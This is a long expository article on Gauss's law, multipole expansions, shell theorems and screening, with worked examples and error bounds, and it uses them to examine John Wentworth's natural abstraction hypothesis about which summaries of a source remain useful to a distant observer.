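# Gauss's law, multipole expansions and screening: what a distant observer can learn about a source

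## What does it mean to summarise a source from far away?

The electric force between two charges and the gravitational force between two masses both weaken as the square of the distance between them. Far from a cluster of charges or masses, an observer can predict its combined force quite accurately from a few numbers, called multipole moments: the total charge or mass, a measure of how lopsided the cluster is, a measure of how elongated or flattened it is, and so on. Gauss's law relates the total to the field on any closed surface around the cluster, and the multipole expansion orders the remaining moments by how fast their effects fade with distance. In salt water, metals and ionised gases, where some of the charges can move, a distant observer may be unable to detect even the total charge, because the mobile charges gather round any extra charge and cancel its distant field, an effect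 called screening.

These results are old and well tested. A newer question, from research on artificial intelligence, is whether they are examples of a more general pattern in which the world determines which summaries are useful at a distance. If so, very different observers would arrive at the same summaries. Alternatively, multipole moments may be useful only because of peculiarities of a small family of field equations.

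### The inverse-square laws

Call the charges or masses that produce a field its source, and suppose that the source fits inside a ball of radius a. Coulomb's law gives the force between two point charges Q and q at rest, a distance r apart:

F = Qq / (4πε₀r²)

Here ε₀, the electric constant, sets the strength of electric forces. Like charges repel and unlike charges attract. Newton's law of gravitation has the same form, with masses M and m in place of the charges, Newton's constant G in front, and attraction only:

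F = GMm / r²

Tong (2015), in the Cambridge lecture notes *Electromagnetism*, calculates that the electric repulsion between two electrons is about 10⁴² times stronger than their gravitational attraction, whatever the separation. Gravity nonetheless dominates among planets and stars because mass is always positive and accumulates, while the positive and negative charges in bulk matter cancel almost perfectly. In *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, Richard Feynman illustrates this by noting that if two people at arm's length each had one per cent more electrons than protons, they would repel each other with enough force to lift a weight equal to that of the entire Earth. A star's total mass is never zero, so it always comes first in a summary of the star's gravity. The total charge of a water molecule is zero, so the summary of its electric field starts with the dipole moment, which measures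 how lopsided the charge distribution is.

Forces from several charges simply add. This is the principle of superposition, and it allows physicists to speak of a field, the force that a unit charge would experience at each point of space, as the sum of the fields of all the separate charges. A field has a size and a direction at each point, so it takes three numbers to describe. For charges at rest there is a shortcut: a potential φ, one number per point, whose downhill slope gives the field (in symbols, E = −∇φ). A point charge has the potential Q/(4πε₀r), and a point mass has −GM/r. For a source with charge density ρ, superposition gives

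φ(x) = (1/4πε₀) ∫ ρ(x′) / |x − x′| d³x′

where x is the observer's position and x′ runs over the source. The same potential obeys Poisson's equation:

∇²φ = −ρ/ε₀

The operator ∇² compares a function's value at a point with its average immediately around that point, so where there is positive charge the potential is higher than the average around it. Outside the source ρ is zero, and Poisson's equation becomes Laplace's equation, ∇²φ = 0. The potential at each point there equals its average over any sphere centred on that point, provided no charge lies within the sphere. For gravity, Poisson's equation is ∇²φ = 4πGρ, where ρ is the mass density, and Laplace's equation is the same.

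All this holds for sources at rest. Feynman warned his students that Coulomb's law is not exactly true for moving charges, which also exert magnetic forces and whose influence arrives with a delay.

The integral for φ contains every detail of the source, and Tong remarks that a very complicated charge distribution produces an equally complicated field. The field simplifies only far away, where the distance r is much larger than the source's size a. There one can expand 1/|x − x′| in powers of a/r, and the expansion begins with the potential of a point charge Q.

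### The astronomer's point masses

In his 2020 post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the independent AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes abstraction as keeping the information that is relevant to things far away and discarding the rest. One of his examples is gravitational. An astronomer who wants to predict the Sun's path treats the other stars as point masses, because at such distances the arrangement of matter inside each star hardly matters, apart from its total mass and centre of mass. Another example is a computer adding 4 and 3. The exact voltages on the chip make no difference to anything more than a few microns away, except through the numbers they represent.

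He also put the criterion in terms of probability. Let X stand for the details of the star, let Y stand for any variables far from it, and let f(X) be a summary of X. The summary is good enough if

P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)]

In words, someone who already knows f(X) would predict Y no better after learning all of X. The definition ignores the details of things near X. To judge how one lump of the star affects the Sun, for example, Wentworth averages over the other lumps. He also gives a version for planning, in which an intervention on X must affect far-away things only through f(X).

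The definition needs its reference to distance. In a second 2020 post, *public static what is abstraction*, Wentworth considers defining an abstraction as any model that answers some chosen set of questions about a system, but finds this too permissive. Any map would qualify if we could choose exactly the questions it answers. Restricting the questions to those about far-away things prevents us from doing this.

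The natural abstraction hypothesis goes well beyond the criterion. As Wentworth states it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information about a system that is relevant far away has, for most systems, far fewer dimensions than the system itself, and these short summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. He also proposes that a wide variety of minds, human or artificial, would learn roughly the same ones. If he is right, AI systems will reliably acquire concepts close to human ones, and alignment becomes much simpler. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critique by Leon Lang and co-authors, separates the claim that minds converge on the same abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are. The astronomer example shows why the two claims need separate evidence. Astronomers all use mass and centre of mass, but they also share textbooks,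 so their agreement is weak evidence about minds in general. It also doesn't show that a given mathematical definition picks out those two quantities.

### Forces with nothing in between

Wentworth's usual explanation of why detail disappears does not obviously fit his own example of the astronomer. In the second 2020 post he supposes that many variables lie between two distant things, and that noise in them wipes out the fine detail. His later result, *The Telephone Theorem*, concerns layers of such variables arranged in a chain. In Filan's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he ties the in-between variables to the speed of light, since a thing can interact directly only with its neighbours in space and time.

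Taken at face value, Coulomb's law and Newton's law describe a direct interaction between every pair of bodies. Each lump of a star attracts each lump of the Sun across light years, and the formula includes nothing that lies between them. If we draw the bodies as dots and join every pair that interacts, every dot is joined to every other. No two dots are then far apart in Wentworth's sense, and there is no chain along which noise could build up.

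Fields connect distant particles through local interactions, and Tong calls this locality their one overriding advantage. A particle affects the field only where the particle is. The disturbance then takes time to spread from point to point before it acts on another particle elsewhere. Denker (2015), in *Short-Range Couplings, Long-Range Net Interactions*, illustrates this with two people facing each other on an ice rink. One throws a baseball, the other catches it, and they glide apart. Somebody who ignored the ball could correctly describe the net effect as a force across the gap, although every push was between a hand and the ball. Denker treats the two leaves of an electroscope (an instrument whose metal leaves spread apart when it holds charge) in the same way. They repel each other without touching, while each leaf interacts only with the field at its own position.

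A writer in Scientific American is less impressed by the achievement, saying that fields began as a notational convenience and let physicists describe electromagnetism in a way that was, at least formally, local. This doubt is stronger for charges at rest, because Poisson's equation contains no time and, read literally, changes the potential everywhere at once when a charge moves. But a summary doesn't require a travelling signal, only something between the source and the observer through which all the influence must pass, and the static equations provide that. If a sphere encloses the source, the potential on the sphere and any charges outside it together determine the potential at every point outside. An observer who knew both would learn nothing more about the potential outside by looking inside the sphere. A series of larger and larger spheres gives the kind of layers Wentworth's argument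 requires, and he describes nested spheres in Filan's interview, though in four-dimensional spacetime.

But these layers contain no noise. In a vacuum, the potential on one sphere determines the potential on the next, and the details of the source grow fainter, some faster than others, until they fall below the precision of the observer's instruments. One reader of the second 2020 post raised a similar difficulty about a brick wall. The wall hides what is behind it, but calling it noisy seems odd when the ordinary word is opaque. So although the field restores locality, the usual argument for natural abstraction does not carry over unchanged to static fields.

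### What an "exact" summary could be

Physicists call the summary of a distant source exact in some contexts and approximate in others. Both descriptions are correct because they apply to different claims.

The flux of a field through a closed surface is the integral, over the surface, of the field's component perpendicular to it. By Gauss's law, the electric flux through any closed surface is exactly the charge inside divided by ε₀, whatever the surface's shape and however far it is from the source. But the flux gives only the total charge, and to measure it an observer must in general go all the way around the source.

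Each multipole moment is a weighted integral of the source density. Order l = 0 is the total, l = 1 the dipole, l = 2 the quadrupole, and so on without end. Together the moments give the static potential exactly at every point outside a ball that contains the source, though an infinite list is hardly a summary. The moments do not determine the source. As Tong's examples show, a uniform ball and a hollow shell with the same total charge have identical fields outside, and hence identical moments.

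The astronomer uses a truncated list of multipole moments, which gives an approximation whose error can be calculated. Suppose two equal stars with total mass M are held in place, each a distance a from their midpoint. An observer on the line through both stars, at a distance r from the midpoint, finds the potential −GMr/(r² − a²). A single point mass M at the midpoint would give −GM/r, which is too weak by the fraction a²/r². That is one per cent at r = 10a and one part in a million at r = 1000a. If the astronomer puts the point mass at the nearer star instead, the potential is too strong by the fraction a/r, which is ten per cent at r = 10a. This is why Wentworth's example uses the centre of mass. If the total mass is known, the centre of mass gives the same information as the dipole moment. The dipole moment is zero when measured from the centre of mass, so the error begins with the quadrupole.

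If one keeps every moment up to order L, the error is at most (a/r)^(L+1) / (1 − a/r) as a fraction of GM/r. The same bound holds for charges of both signs if one replaces the total charge by the sum of the charges' magnitudes, since the total may be zero. A star the size of the Sun, four light years away, has a/r of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so its shape can alter its potential by less than one part in 10¹⁵.

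### Screening and screening off

In physics, screening occurs when mobile charges gather round a charge and cancel its distant field. Screening off is a different idea, from statistics, in which two variables become independent once a third is known. Wentworth relies on it in the second 2020 post, where he expects the exact voltages in distant parts of a chip to be roughly independent given the binary values they represent. In the same sense, a star's mass and centre of mass screen off its interior from the path of the Sun.

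Physical screening and statistical screening off can occur separately, and they have nearly opposite consequences for a summary. Around a charge in a vacuum there is no physical screening. The flux gives the total charge at every distance, and far enough away the total approximately screens off everything else about the source. In salt water the ions screen the charge, and even the total can't be determined from the static field far away. Physical screening therefore removes the number that statistical screening off depends on in a vacuum.

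Screening off also requires probabilities, which Coulomb's law does not supply. An observer who knows where all the charges are has nothing left to predict. We therefore have to specify which sources the observer thinks possible and how precise the measurements are, and how much a few moments screen off depends on both. A distant observer with a crude instrument may learn only the source's total charge, but a better instrument at the same spot also detects the dipole, so the total charge alone no longer screens off the rest.

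## What does Gauss's law fix at every distance?

By Gauss's law, an observer at any distance can determine a source's total charge exactly, because the electric force weakens with distance by the same factor as the area of a sphere grows.

### The flux theorem

Put a point charge q inside a closed surface of any shape, and consider a small patch of the surface, of area dS, at a distance r from the charge. The field there has strength q/(4πε₀r²) and points directly away from q. If θ is the angle between the field and the patch's outward perpendicular, the flux through the patch is

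q cos θ dS / (4πε₀r²)

Seen from q, a tilted patch looks smaller by the factor cos θ. The quantity dS cos θ / r² is the patch's solid angle dΩ, which is the area of its projection onto a sphere of radius one centred on q. The flux through the patch is therefore q dΩ / (4πε₀), which depends on the solid angle but not separately on the distance. A patch twice as far away needs four times the area to cover the same solid angle, but the field there is a quarter as strong. The patches together cover a solid angle of 4π, so the total flux is q/ε₀.

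If the surface has folds, a ray from q may leave it, re-enter and leave again. Each crossing takes up the same solid angle, and entries count as negative. A ray that starts inside leaves once more than it enters, so the answer is unchanged. A ray from a charge outside the surface enters as often as it leaves, so that charge contributes nothing. Superposition then gives the law for any number of charges, where Q is the total charge inside:

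∮ E · dS = Q/ε₀

The gravitational version has −4πGM on the right, which is negative because the field points inwards. This version came first. The 1813 work by Carl Friedrich Gauss that gave the law its name, listed in nLab's *Gauss law*, is about the attraction of ellipsoids.

The law also holds in the small. Apply it to a tiny box and divide by the box's volume. As the box shrinks, the flux per unit volume becomes the divergence of the field, written ∇·E, and the charge per unit volume becomes the density ρ:

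∇·E = ρ/ε₀

The flux through a large closed surface is the sum of the fluxes out of the tiny boxes that fill its interior, because flux leaving one box through a shared wall enters its neighbour and cancels in the sum. Substituting E = −∇φ into the differential form of the law gives Poisson's equation.

The surface can have any size or shape. Nave, in *Gauss's Law*, imagines a probe that measures the field perpendicular to its own small area. Moving the probe over an entire closed surface and adding up field times area would give the net charge inside, however that charge was arranged. This result depends on the inverse-square law. If the force fell as 1/r^2.1, the flux through a sphere around a charge would drop by about 21 per cent with every tenfold increase in radius, so the total would depend on the sphere's radius as well as the charge.

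The proof starts from Coulomb's law and so covers only charges at rest, but Gauss's law also holds for moving charges. It is one of Maxwell's equations, the general laws of electricity and magnetism, of which Coulomb's law is a special case. If a charge moves steadily at 80 per cent of the speed of light, its field directly ahead and behind is only 36 per cent of Coulomb's value at the same distance from the charge's present position, while its field at right angles to the motion is 167 per cent of that value. The flux through any closed surface around the charge is still exactly q/ε₀. The neutrality of atoms is good evidence for this. The innermost electrons of a gold atom move at more than half the speed of light, and hydrogen's electron moves at less than one per cent of it. If speed altered the flux, heavy atoms would carry a net charge that experimenters could easily detect.

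### Spheres that act like points

Flux is one number for a whole surface, but symmetry can turn it into the field at every point. Take a spherically symmetric source of total charge Q. Rotating the source about the line from its centre to the observer changes nothing, so the field at the observer must point along that line. It must also have the same strength E(r) everywhere on a sphere of radius r. The flux through that sphere is then 4πr²E(r), and Gauss's law gives

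E(r) = Q / (4πε₀r²)

This is exactly the field of a point charge Q at the centre. The field inside a hollow shell is zero by the same argument, because a sphere drawn there encloses no charge. Newton published both results, together called the shell theorem, for gravity in 1687.

Carimalo (2026), in *A note on Gurzadyan's theorem*, asks which potentials u(r) for a unit mass make a uniform shell act on outside bodies as a point at its centre. The shell's potential at the observer is its mass times the average of u over the shell. That average equals the value at the centre, for shells of every size that leave the observer outside, only if u obeys Laplace's equation. The only solutions that depend on distance alone are K₁/r + K₂, where K₁ and K₂ are constants, so the force must be inverse-square. The zero field inside the shell then follows from a symmetry: the average is unchanged if the shell's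 radius b and the observer's distance a are swapped. Since the average doesn't depend on b when the observer is outside, it doesn't depend on a when the observer is inside, so the potential there is constant and the force is zero.

This requirement is slightly too strict, because two potentials that differ by a constant produce the same force. Carimalo shows that if only the forces have to match, ∇²u may be any constant, and u may include a term proportional to r². The force from that term grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. The term is allowed because the average squared distance from the observer to the points of the shell is a² + b², and b² stays the same as the observer moves. So the laws that meet the condition are the inverse-square force, the linear force, and sums of the two. A solid ball adds no further condition, because a law that works for one uniform shell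 works for any spherically symmetric body, as Phan (2025) points out in *On the Derivation of the Cosmological Gurzadyan's Theorem*. The theorem is named after V. G. Gurzadyan, who in 1985 connected the linear force with the cosmological constant, the term in Einstein's equations that accelerates the expansion of the universe. Related results go back to at least 1949.

In one respect the linear force is even easier to summarise than gravity. Each piece of a body pulls with a force k m (x − x′), where k is a constant, m the mass of the piece, x′ its position and x the observer's. These pulls add up to kM times the observer's displacement from the body's centre of mass, where M is the body's total mass. This holds for a body of any shape at any distance, even inside the body, so the total mass and centre of mass determine the force exactly, with no quadrupole or other correction.

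But the linear force has no flux theorem. Its flux through a closed surface is proportional to the volume enclosed, and is the same whether the mass is inside or outside. Carimalo remarks that treating the field's divergence as a density of sources would imply sources spread uniformly through all space. The linear force therefore lets a source act like a point, but does not let an observer find the enclosed mass from the flux. Only the inverse-square force allows both.

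The Yukawa force, which physicists use for the attraction between nucleons, shows what happens when a law has a range. Its potential is e^(−λr)/r, where 1/λ is the range. Tse, Markowich and Phan (2025), in *Generalizing Shell Theorem to Constant Curvature Spaces in All Dimensions and Topologies*, and Carimalo both find that a shell of radius b still acts as a point at its centre, but with its strength multiplied by

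sinh(λb) / (λb)

The factor exceeds one because the near side of the shell adds more to the field by being closer than the far side takes away by being farther. A shell whose radius equals the range acts as if it were about 18 per cent heavier, and one whose radius is five times the range acts as if it were almost fifteen times heavier. An outside observer can't separate the mass from the radius, since a light, wide shell and a heavy, narrow one can produce identical fields. The flux doesn't separate them either. Around a point source, it falls to 74 per cent of its value close to the source at a distance of one range, and to 0.05 per cent at ten.

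Both analyses also allow potentials that oscillate, such as cos(ωr)/r, for which the factor is sin(ωb)/(ωb). This factor is zero when b = π/ω, so a shell of that radius would exert no force on anything outside it, however heavy it was. An outside observer could not determine the shell's mass from its force.

### One number and no directions

A charge +q and a charge −q a small distance d apart produce a field, even though the flux through any surface enclosing both is exactly zero. On the line through the charges, at a distance 10d from their midpoint, the field is about a fifth as strong as that of +q alone would be. It points outwards on one side of the pair and inwards on the other, so the two contributions to the flux cancel. The dipole moment, the first of the higher moments, describes this field, and Gauss's law by itself does not determine it.

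The flux therefore fixes the field's total over a sphere, but not how the field varies with direction. Even for a single charge, Gauss's law permits fields very different from Coulomb's. Giddings (2019), in *Gravitational dressing, soft charges, and perturbative gravitational splitting*, considers a radial field that falls as 1/r² but varies in strength with direction. Almost all of the field can lie in a narrow cone. As long as its strength summed over all directions gives the right total, the flux through every sphere around the charge is q/ε₀ and Gauss's law holds everywhere.

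A charge at rest doesn't normally have such a field, because static fields must also obey ∇ × E = 0, which means that carrying a test charge round any closed loop takes no net work. In the torch-beam field, the beam could push a test charge outwards, and the charge could then be moved sideways into the dark and brought back without any work, so the field would do net work over the loop. Tong stresses that Gauss's law is enough by itself only when symmetry ensures that the second equation holds, as it does for a sphere. In general, both equations are needed, and together they let the charge density determine the static field uniquely.

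### Why a source can't hide its total

The total has a protection that the dipole lacks. A source can lose its dipole moment by rearranging itself: push +q and −q together and the moment goes to zero. No rearrangement alters the total, because electric charge is conserved, and conserved locally. Charge can't vanish in one place and appear in another; it has to travel through the places in between. If J is the current density, the rate at which charge flows through unit area, then

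∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0

Integrating the continuity equation over a region shows that the enclosed charge decreases at a rate equal to the current flowing out through the boundary. Together with Gauss's law, this means that the flux through a fixed closed surface changes only when charge crosses the surface. Charges inside can move around or annihilate in pairs without changing the flux.

Maxwell's equations have this built in. One of them relates the curl of the magnetic field to the current and the changing electric field:

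∇ × B = μ₀J + μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t

Here μ₀ is the magnetic constant. The divergence of a curl is zero, so taking the divergence of both sides gives ∂(ε₀∇·E)/∂t = −∇·J. By charge conservation, the right-hand side equals ∂ρ/∂t, so if Gauss's law holds at one moment, it holds at all later moments. A source whose total charge changed without any current would contradict the equations.

Local charge conservation also explains why Gauss's law does not require signals faster than light, even though the flux through a sphere one light year in radius equals the charge inside it at the same moment. That charge can change only by crossing the sphere, so whatever alters the flux happens at the sphere, not a light year away.

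Gauss's law allows a stronger conclusion in Newtonian gravity than in electrostatics, because mass is never negative. *Anti-gravity à la Carlotto-Schoen* (Chruściel, 2016) supposes that gravity vanishes throughout some region stretching to infinity, however narrow. In empty space, a potential that is constant on any small patch is constant everywhere connected to it, so the field is zero on every large sphere. The flux is then zero, so the total mass is zero, which means there is no mass at all. For charges, the same argument shows only that the total is zero, which a mixture of positive and negative charge can satisfy. In Einstein's theory, Carlotto and Schoen discovered that such regions can exist around real masses.

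### Coulomb's field outside any arrangement

In Maxwell's theory, a source's total charge is the only thing about it that must be determined by the outside field at a single instant. The electric field at that instant has to satisfy Gauss's law, but not ∇ × E = 0, which applies only when nothing is changing.

Giddings uses this freedom to run all the field lines of each charge in a bounded region through a thin tube, inside the region, to a chosen point y in it. From y, the combined flux spreads evenly in all directions, as though the total charge Q sat there. Gauss's law holds at each charge, whose flux all goes into its tube, and at y, where as much flux leaves as arrives. Outside the region, the field is exactly Coulomb's for a charge Q at y. Two arrangements with the same total charge can therefore have identical fields outside at that instant, whatever their dipoles and other moments.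 Donnelly and Giddings (2017), in *How is quantum information localized in gravity?*, use this construction in the quantum theory of electromagnetism and conclude that outside measurements can in general detect only the total charge. They reach a similar conclusion for weak gravitational fields, where total energy, momentum and angular momentum are among the quantities that remain visible.

Thin tubes are an awkward idealisation, as the field inside them is enormous. Chruściel explains how to join two fields smoothly. Let E₁ be the field wanted inside a radius R₁ and E₂ the field wanted outside a larger radius R₂, with no charge in the gap. First fade one into the other across the gap:

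E = χE₁ + (1 − χ)E₂

where χ falls smoothly from 1 to 0. This mixture has the divergence ∇χ·(E₁ − E₂), as if there were charge in the gap. To remove it, subtract a field ψ²∇u. The function ψ drops so quickly to zero at both edges that the correction leaves the fields beyond the gap alone, and u has to solve

∇·(ψ²∇u) = ∇χ·(E₁ − E₂)

A correction that vanishes at both edges of the gap carries no net flux out of it, so it can only remove spurious charge that adds up to zero. The only condition for this is that the flux of E₁ through the inner sphere equals the flux of E₂ through the outer one. Chruściel's example has no charges anywhere, so both fluxes are zero. If the charges inside R₁ add up to Q, both fluxes must equal Q/ε₀, so E₂ can be the Coulomb field of a point charge Q. For the pair +q and −q, the total charge is zero, so E₂ can be zero everywhere beyond R₂.

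Such a field can't last. ∇ × E is not zero in the gap, so a magnetic field begins to grow there and electromagnetic waves spread out. Suppose the charges stay still, there is no magnetic field at the start, and the field beyond R₂ is exactly Coulomb's. An observer at distance r from the centre measures Coulomb's field until the time (r − R₂)/c, where c is the speed of light. A pulse then passes, and after (r + R₂)/c the observer measures the ordinary static field of the charges, including the dipole. If R₂ is one metre and the observer is 300 metres away, the observer measures Coulomb's field for about a microsecond, and the pulse lasts less than seven nanoseconds.

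In Giddings's interpretation, any link between the charges and the outside field beyond the total charge depends on how the two were prepared. This usually makes no practical difference to astronomers and chemists, because their sources have been in place for much longer than light takes to cross the distance. But an observer can find the total charge from the flux without assuming anything about the source's past, while inferring a dipole moment from the outside field requires assuming that the source has been still for long enough or that its motion is known.

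## How does the multipole expansion order the remaining detail?

Two sources with the same total charge can have different static fields outside, and the multipole expansion orders these differences by how quickly they decrease with distance. We assume the source has been at rest long enough for its field to settle, so the potential obeys Laplace's equation everywhere outside it. In Gaussian units, which drop the factor 1/(4πε₀), a charge q has the potential q/r. The gravitational case follows by replacing q with m and multiplying by −G.

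### Along a line

Put a single charge q on the z-axis at z = s, with the observer farther out on the same axis at z = r. The distance between them is r − s, and because s is smaller than r, the potential is the sum of a geometric series:

q/(r − s) = q/r + qs/r² + qs²/r³ + qs³/r⁴ + …

If there are several charges on the axis, their series add term by term. The number multiplying 1/r^(l+1) is then

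M_l = Σ qᵢ sᵢ^l

where charge qᵢ sits at z = sᵢ. M₀ is the total charge, M₁ the dipole moment and M₂ the quadrupole moment. Each M_l depends only on the source, and each power of 1/r depends only on the observer.

For a charge +2q at z = a and a charge +q at z = −a, M_l is 3qa^l when l is even and qa^l when l is odd. On the positive z axis at r = 10a, the exact potential is 2q/(9a) + q/(11a), or 0.313131… in units of q/a. The series gives 0.3 + 0.01 + 0.003 + 0.0001 and so on. At r = 2a the exact potential is 2.3333…, and the series converges much more slowly.

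| Highest order kept | Sum at r = 10a | Error | Sum at r = 2a | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 4.2% | 1.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1% | 1.75 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.04% | 2.125 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.3131 | 0.01% | 2.1875 | 6.3% |

Every two further terms divide the error by (r/a)², which is 100 at r = 10a but only 4 at r = 2a, where it takes seven terms to bring the error below one per cent. At r = a/2, between the two charges, the series diverges. The exact potential there is 4.67, but the first four partial sums are 6, 10, 34 and 50, and later ones keep growing.

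The potentials of higher moments fall off faster with distance because they come from charges that nearly cancel. *Multipole Expansion*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas, gives the example of three charges in a row, +q, −2q and +q, a distance a apart. Their total charge and dipole moment are both zero, but their quadrupole moment M₂ is 2qa². At r = 10a the separate potentials are 0.0909, −0.2 and 0.1111, which add up to 0.00202, and the quadrupole term alone gives 0.002. Two opposite charges make the simplest dipole, four charges can make a quadrupole and eight an octupole. *Multipole expansion of electric field* traces the word multipole to this pattern.

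### In every direction

Now let the observer be in any direction, and let γ be the angle, seen from the origin, between the observer and a charge at distance s. By the law of cosines, the distance between them is √(r² + s² − 2rs cos γ). Writing μ = s/r and u = cos γ, we have

1/distance = (1/r)(1 − 2uμ + μ²)^(−1/2)

Expanding this in powers of μ gives

(1/r) [1 + uμ + ½(3u² − 1)μ² + …]

The polynomial in u that multiplies μ^l is the Legendre polynomial P_l(u), named after Adrien-Marie Legendre, who first carried out the expansion in the 1780s. In full,

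1/|x − x′| = Σ (s^l / r^(l+1)) P_l(cos γ)

with the sum running over l = 0, 1, 2 and so on. When the charge and the observer lie in the same direction, every P_l equals 1 and the geometric series returns.

This formula does not yet summarise the source. The angle γ involves both the charge and the observer, as Beatson and Greengard, in *A short course on fast multipole methods*, point out, so an observer who moved to a new direction would have to sum over all the charges again. A result called the addition theorem separates the two:

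P_l(cos γ) = Σ Y_l^(−m)(direction of charge) · Y_l^m(direction of observer)

Here m runs from −l to l. The functions Y_l^m are the spherical harmonics, a standard set of patterns on a sphere. There is one pattern of order 0, which is the same in every direction. The three of order 1 are positive on one half of the sphere and negative on the other, and the five of order 2 include one that is positive at both poles and negative round the equator. (The Y_l^m are complex combinations of these real patterns.) Substituting the theorem into the series gives the multipole expansion:

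φ = Σ (1/r^(l+1)) Σ M_l^m Y_l^m(direction of observer)

M_l^m = Σ qᵢ sᵢ^l Y_l^(−m)(direction of qᵢ)

For a continuous source, the sum over charges becomes an integral over the density. The 2l + 1 moments of order l together contribute a potential that falls as r^−(l+1).

Laplace's equation allows only two dependences on distance for each pattern of order l, r^l and r^−(l+1). The first grows without limit far from the source, so the pattern must fade as r^−(l+1). The source determines only how much of each pattern is present.

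The quadrupole can also be written as a 3 × 3 table, with entries

Q_ij = Σ q (3xᵢxⱼ − s²δᵢⱼ)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the coordinates of a charge, and δᵢⱼ is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The table has nine entries, but it is symmetric, which leaves six, and its diagonal entries add up to zero, which leaves five. The sixth number would be Σ qs², which measures how far the charge spreads from the origin. It doesn't affect the outside potential at all, which is part of the reason why a ball and a shell of equal charge have the same field outside. Fitzpatrick (2014), in notes also titled *Multipole Expansion*, counts only l + 1 independent moments of order l, but l of those are complex numbers, each worth two real ones, so the total is again 2l + 1.

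A source that is symmetric about an axis has at most one non-zero moment of each order, the M_l found along the axis. Measurements of the two-charge source made only on its axis are therefore enough to predict its potential in any other direction. At r = 10a, perpendicular to the axis, the exact potential is 3/√101, or 0.298511. The dipole and octupole terms vanish in that direction, and the terms up to order 4 give 0.3 − 0.0015 + 0.00001125, which agrees with the exact value to six decimal places.

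### A limit on the error

The limit on the astronomer's error applies to any charges that lie within a distance a of the origin. With all moments up to order p, and A for the sum of the charges' absolute values, the error in the potential is at most

(A / (r − a)) · (a/r)^(p+1)

The proof needs one fact about Legendre polynomials, that |P_l(cos γ)| never exceeds 1. To see why, factorise the expression in the square root:

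1 − 2μ cos γ + μ² = (1 − μe^(iγ))(1 − μe^(−iγ))

The inverse square root of each factor expands into a series whose coefficients are all positive. Multiplying the two series shows that P_l(cos γ) is a sum of cosines of multiples of γ with positive coefficients. This sum has its largest absolute value at γ = 0, where P_l = 1.

A charge qᵢ contributes at most |qᵢ| a^l / r^(l+1) to the term of order l. Summing these bounds from order p + 1 onwards gives a geometric series with sum |qᵢ|/(r − a) times (a/r)^(p+1). Summing over the charges then replaces |qᵢ| with A.

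In the two-charge example, A is 3q. At r = 10a, the bounds for p = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.033, 0.0033, 0.00033 and 0.000033, and the actual errors are 0.013, 0.0031, 0.00013 and 0.000031. A single charge at distance a from the origin, directly between the origin and the observer, produces an error exactly equal to the bound, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions about the source.

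The number of moments kept is 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2p + 1), which equals (p + 1)². The bound shows how many are enough for a given precision. If the error must stay below two millionths of A/r, the requirement at different distances is:

| Distance r | Highest order p | Numbers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1a | 162 | 26,569 |
| 2a | 19 | 400 |
| 10a | 5 | 36 |
| 100a | 2 | 9 |
| 1,000a | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000,000a | 0 | 1 |

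The bound depends on the number of charges only through A, so for a given A, nine numbers are as adequate for 10⁵⁷ particles as for a hundred. But the bound limits the absolute error, and for a neutral source that error can be as large as the potential itself. For example, the expansion up to the dipole term gives zero potential for the +q, −2q, +q source. The error at r = 10a is then the whole potential, 0.002q/a, which is within the bound of 0.0044q/a.

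Beatson and Greengard compare such laws with an ideal case, in which the influence of a charge on an observer is a finite sum of products, each with one factor for the charge and one for the observer. A finite list of moments would then give the influence exactly at every distance. The linear force that Carimalo's analysis allows is an example. Its potential is proportional to |x − x′|² = |x|² − 2x·x′ + |x′|², so total mass and centre of mass are enough to determine the force. Coulomb's law needs infinitely many products, so a finite list is always approximate, although the error can be as small as the observer likes.

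### Moving the origin

Every moment above the total involves distances from an origin, and the observer chooses where the origin goes. Let Q be the total charge and D the dipole moment, the sum of each charge times its position. If the origin moves by R, each position x becomes x − R, so

Q′ = Q

D′ = D − QR

The dipole moment of a neutral source is therefore the same from every origin, while that of a charged source can take any value. Baird's *Jackson 4.4 Homework Problem Solution* proves the general rule, which is an exercise in J. D. Jackson's textbook on electrodynamics. A moment of order l is built from products of l coordinates. Writing each old coordinate as a new one plus a constant and multiplying out gives the new moment of order l plus multiples of lower-order moments. If all the lower moments are zero, the moment of order l is the same from both origins. So the lowest non-zero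 moment does not depend on the origin, and the higher ones in general do. For example, the dipole moment of an ion has to be given with its origin, while that of a water molecule, which is neutral, does not.

When Q is not zero, placing the origin at R = D/Q makes the dipole moment vanish. For masses, D/Q is the sum of each mass times its position, divided by the total mass, which is the centre of mass. The total mass is never zero, so this choice of origin is always possible in Newtonian gravity.

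For the charges +2q and +q, the corresponding point is z = a/3. With the origin there, the total charge alone gives 0.3103 for the observer at z = 10a, an error of 0.9 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent from the original origin. The later terms shrink more slowly, however, because one charge now lies 4a/3 from the origin and a ball centred there has to be larger to contain the source. With all moments up to order 3, the error is 0.012 per cent, slightly worse than the 0.010 per cent from the original origin.

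Moving the origin can't in general remove the quadrupole of a neutral source, because the origin's three coordinates would have to satisfy five equations. Baird gives a formula that seems to remove it, but the formula solves only the three equations for the off-diagonal entries of the quadrupole table and leaves the two for the diagonal unsolved.

### The Earth and a distant star

The Earth bulges at the equator, so it has a quadrupole moment even when the origin is its centre of mass. The size of this moment is about 0.00108 times the Earth's mass times the square of its equatorial radius. The Moon's average distance is 60.27 equatorial radii, according to the astronomy page *Earth-Moon system*. At that distance, the quadrupole therefore changes the potential by at most 0.00108/60.27² of the main term, or about 3 parts in 10 million.

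That figure applies above the poles. The Moon stays fairly near the plane of the equator, where P₂ is −½, so its potential differs from that of a point mass by about 1.5 parts in 10 million. The force, which falls off faster, differs by about 4.5 parts in 10 million. The general bound with p = 1 allows an error of 2.8 parts in 10,000, roughly a thousand times more, because it covers bodies of any shape and the Earth is nearly a sphere.

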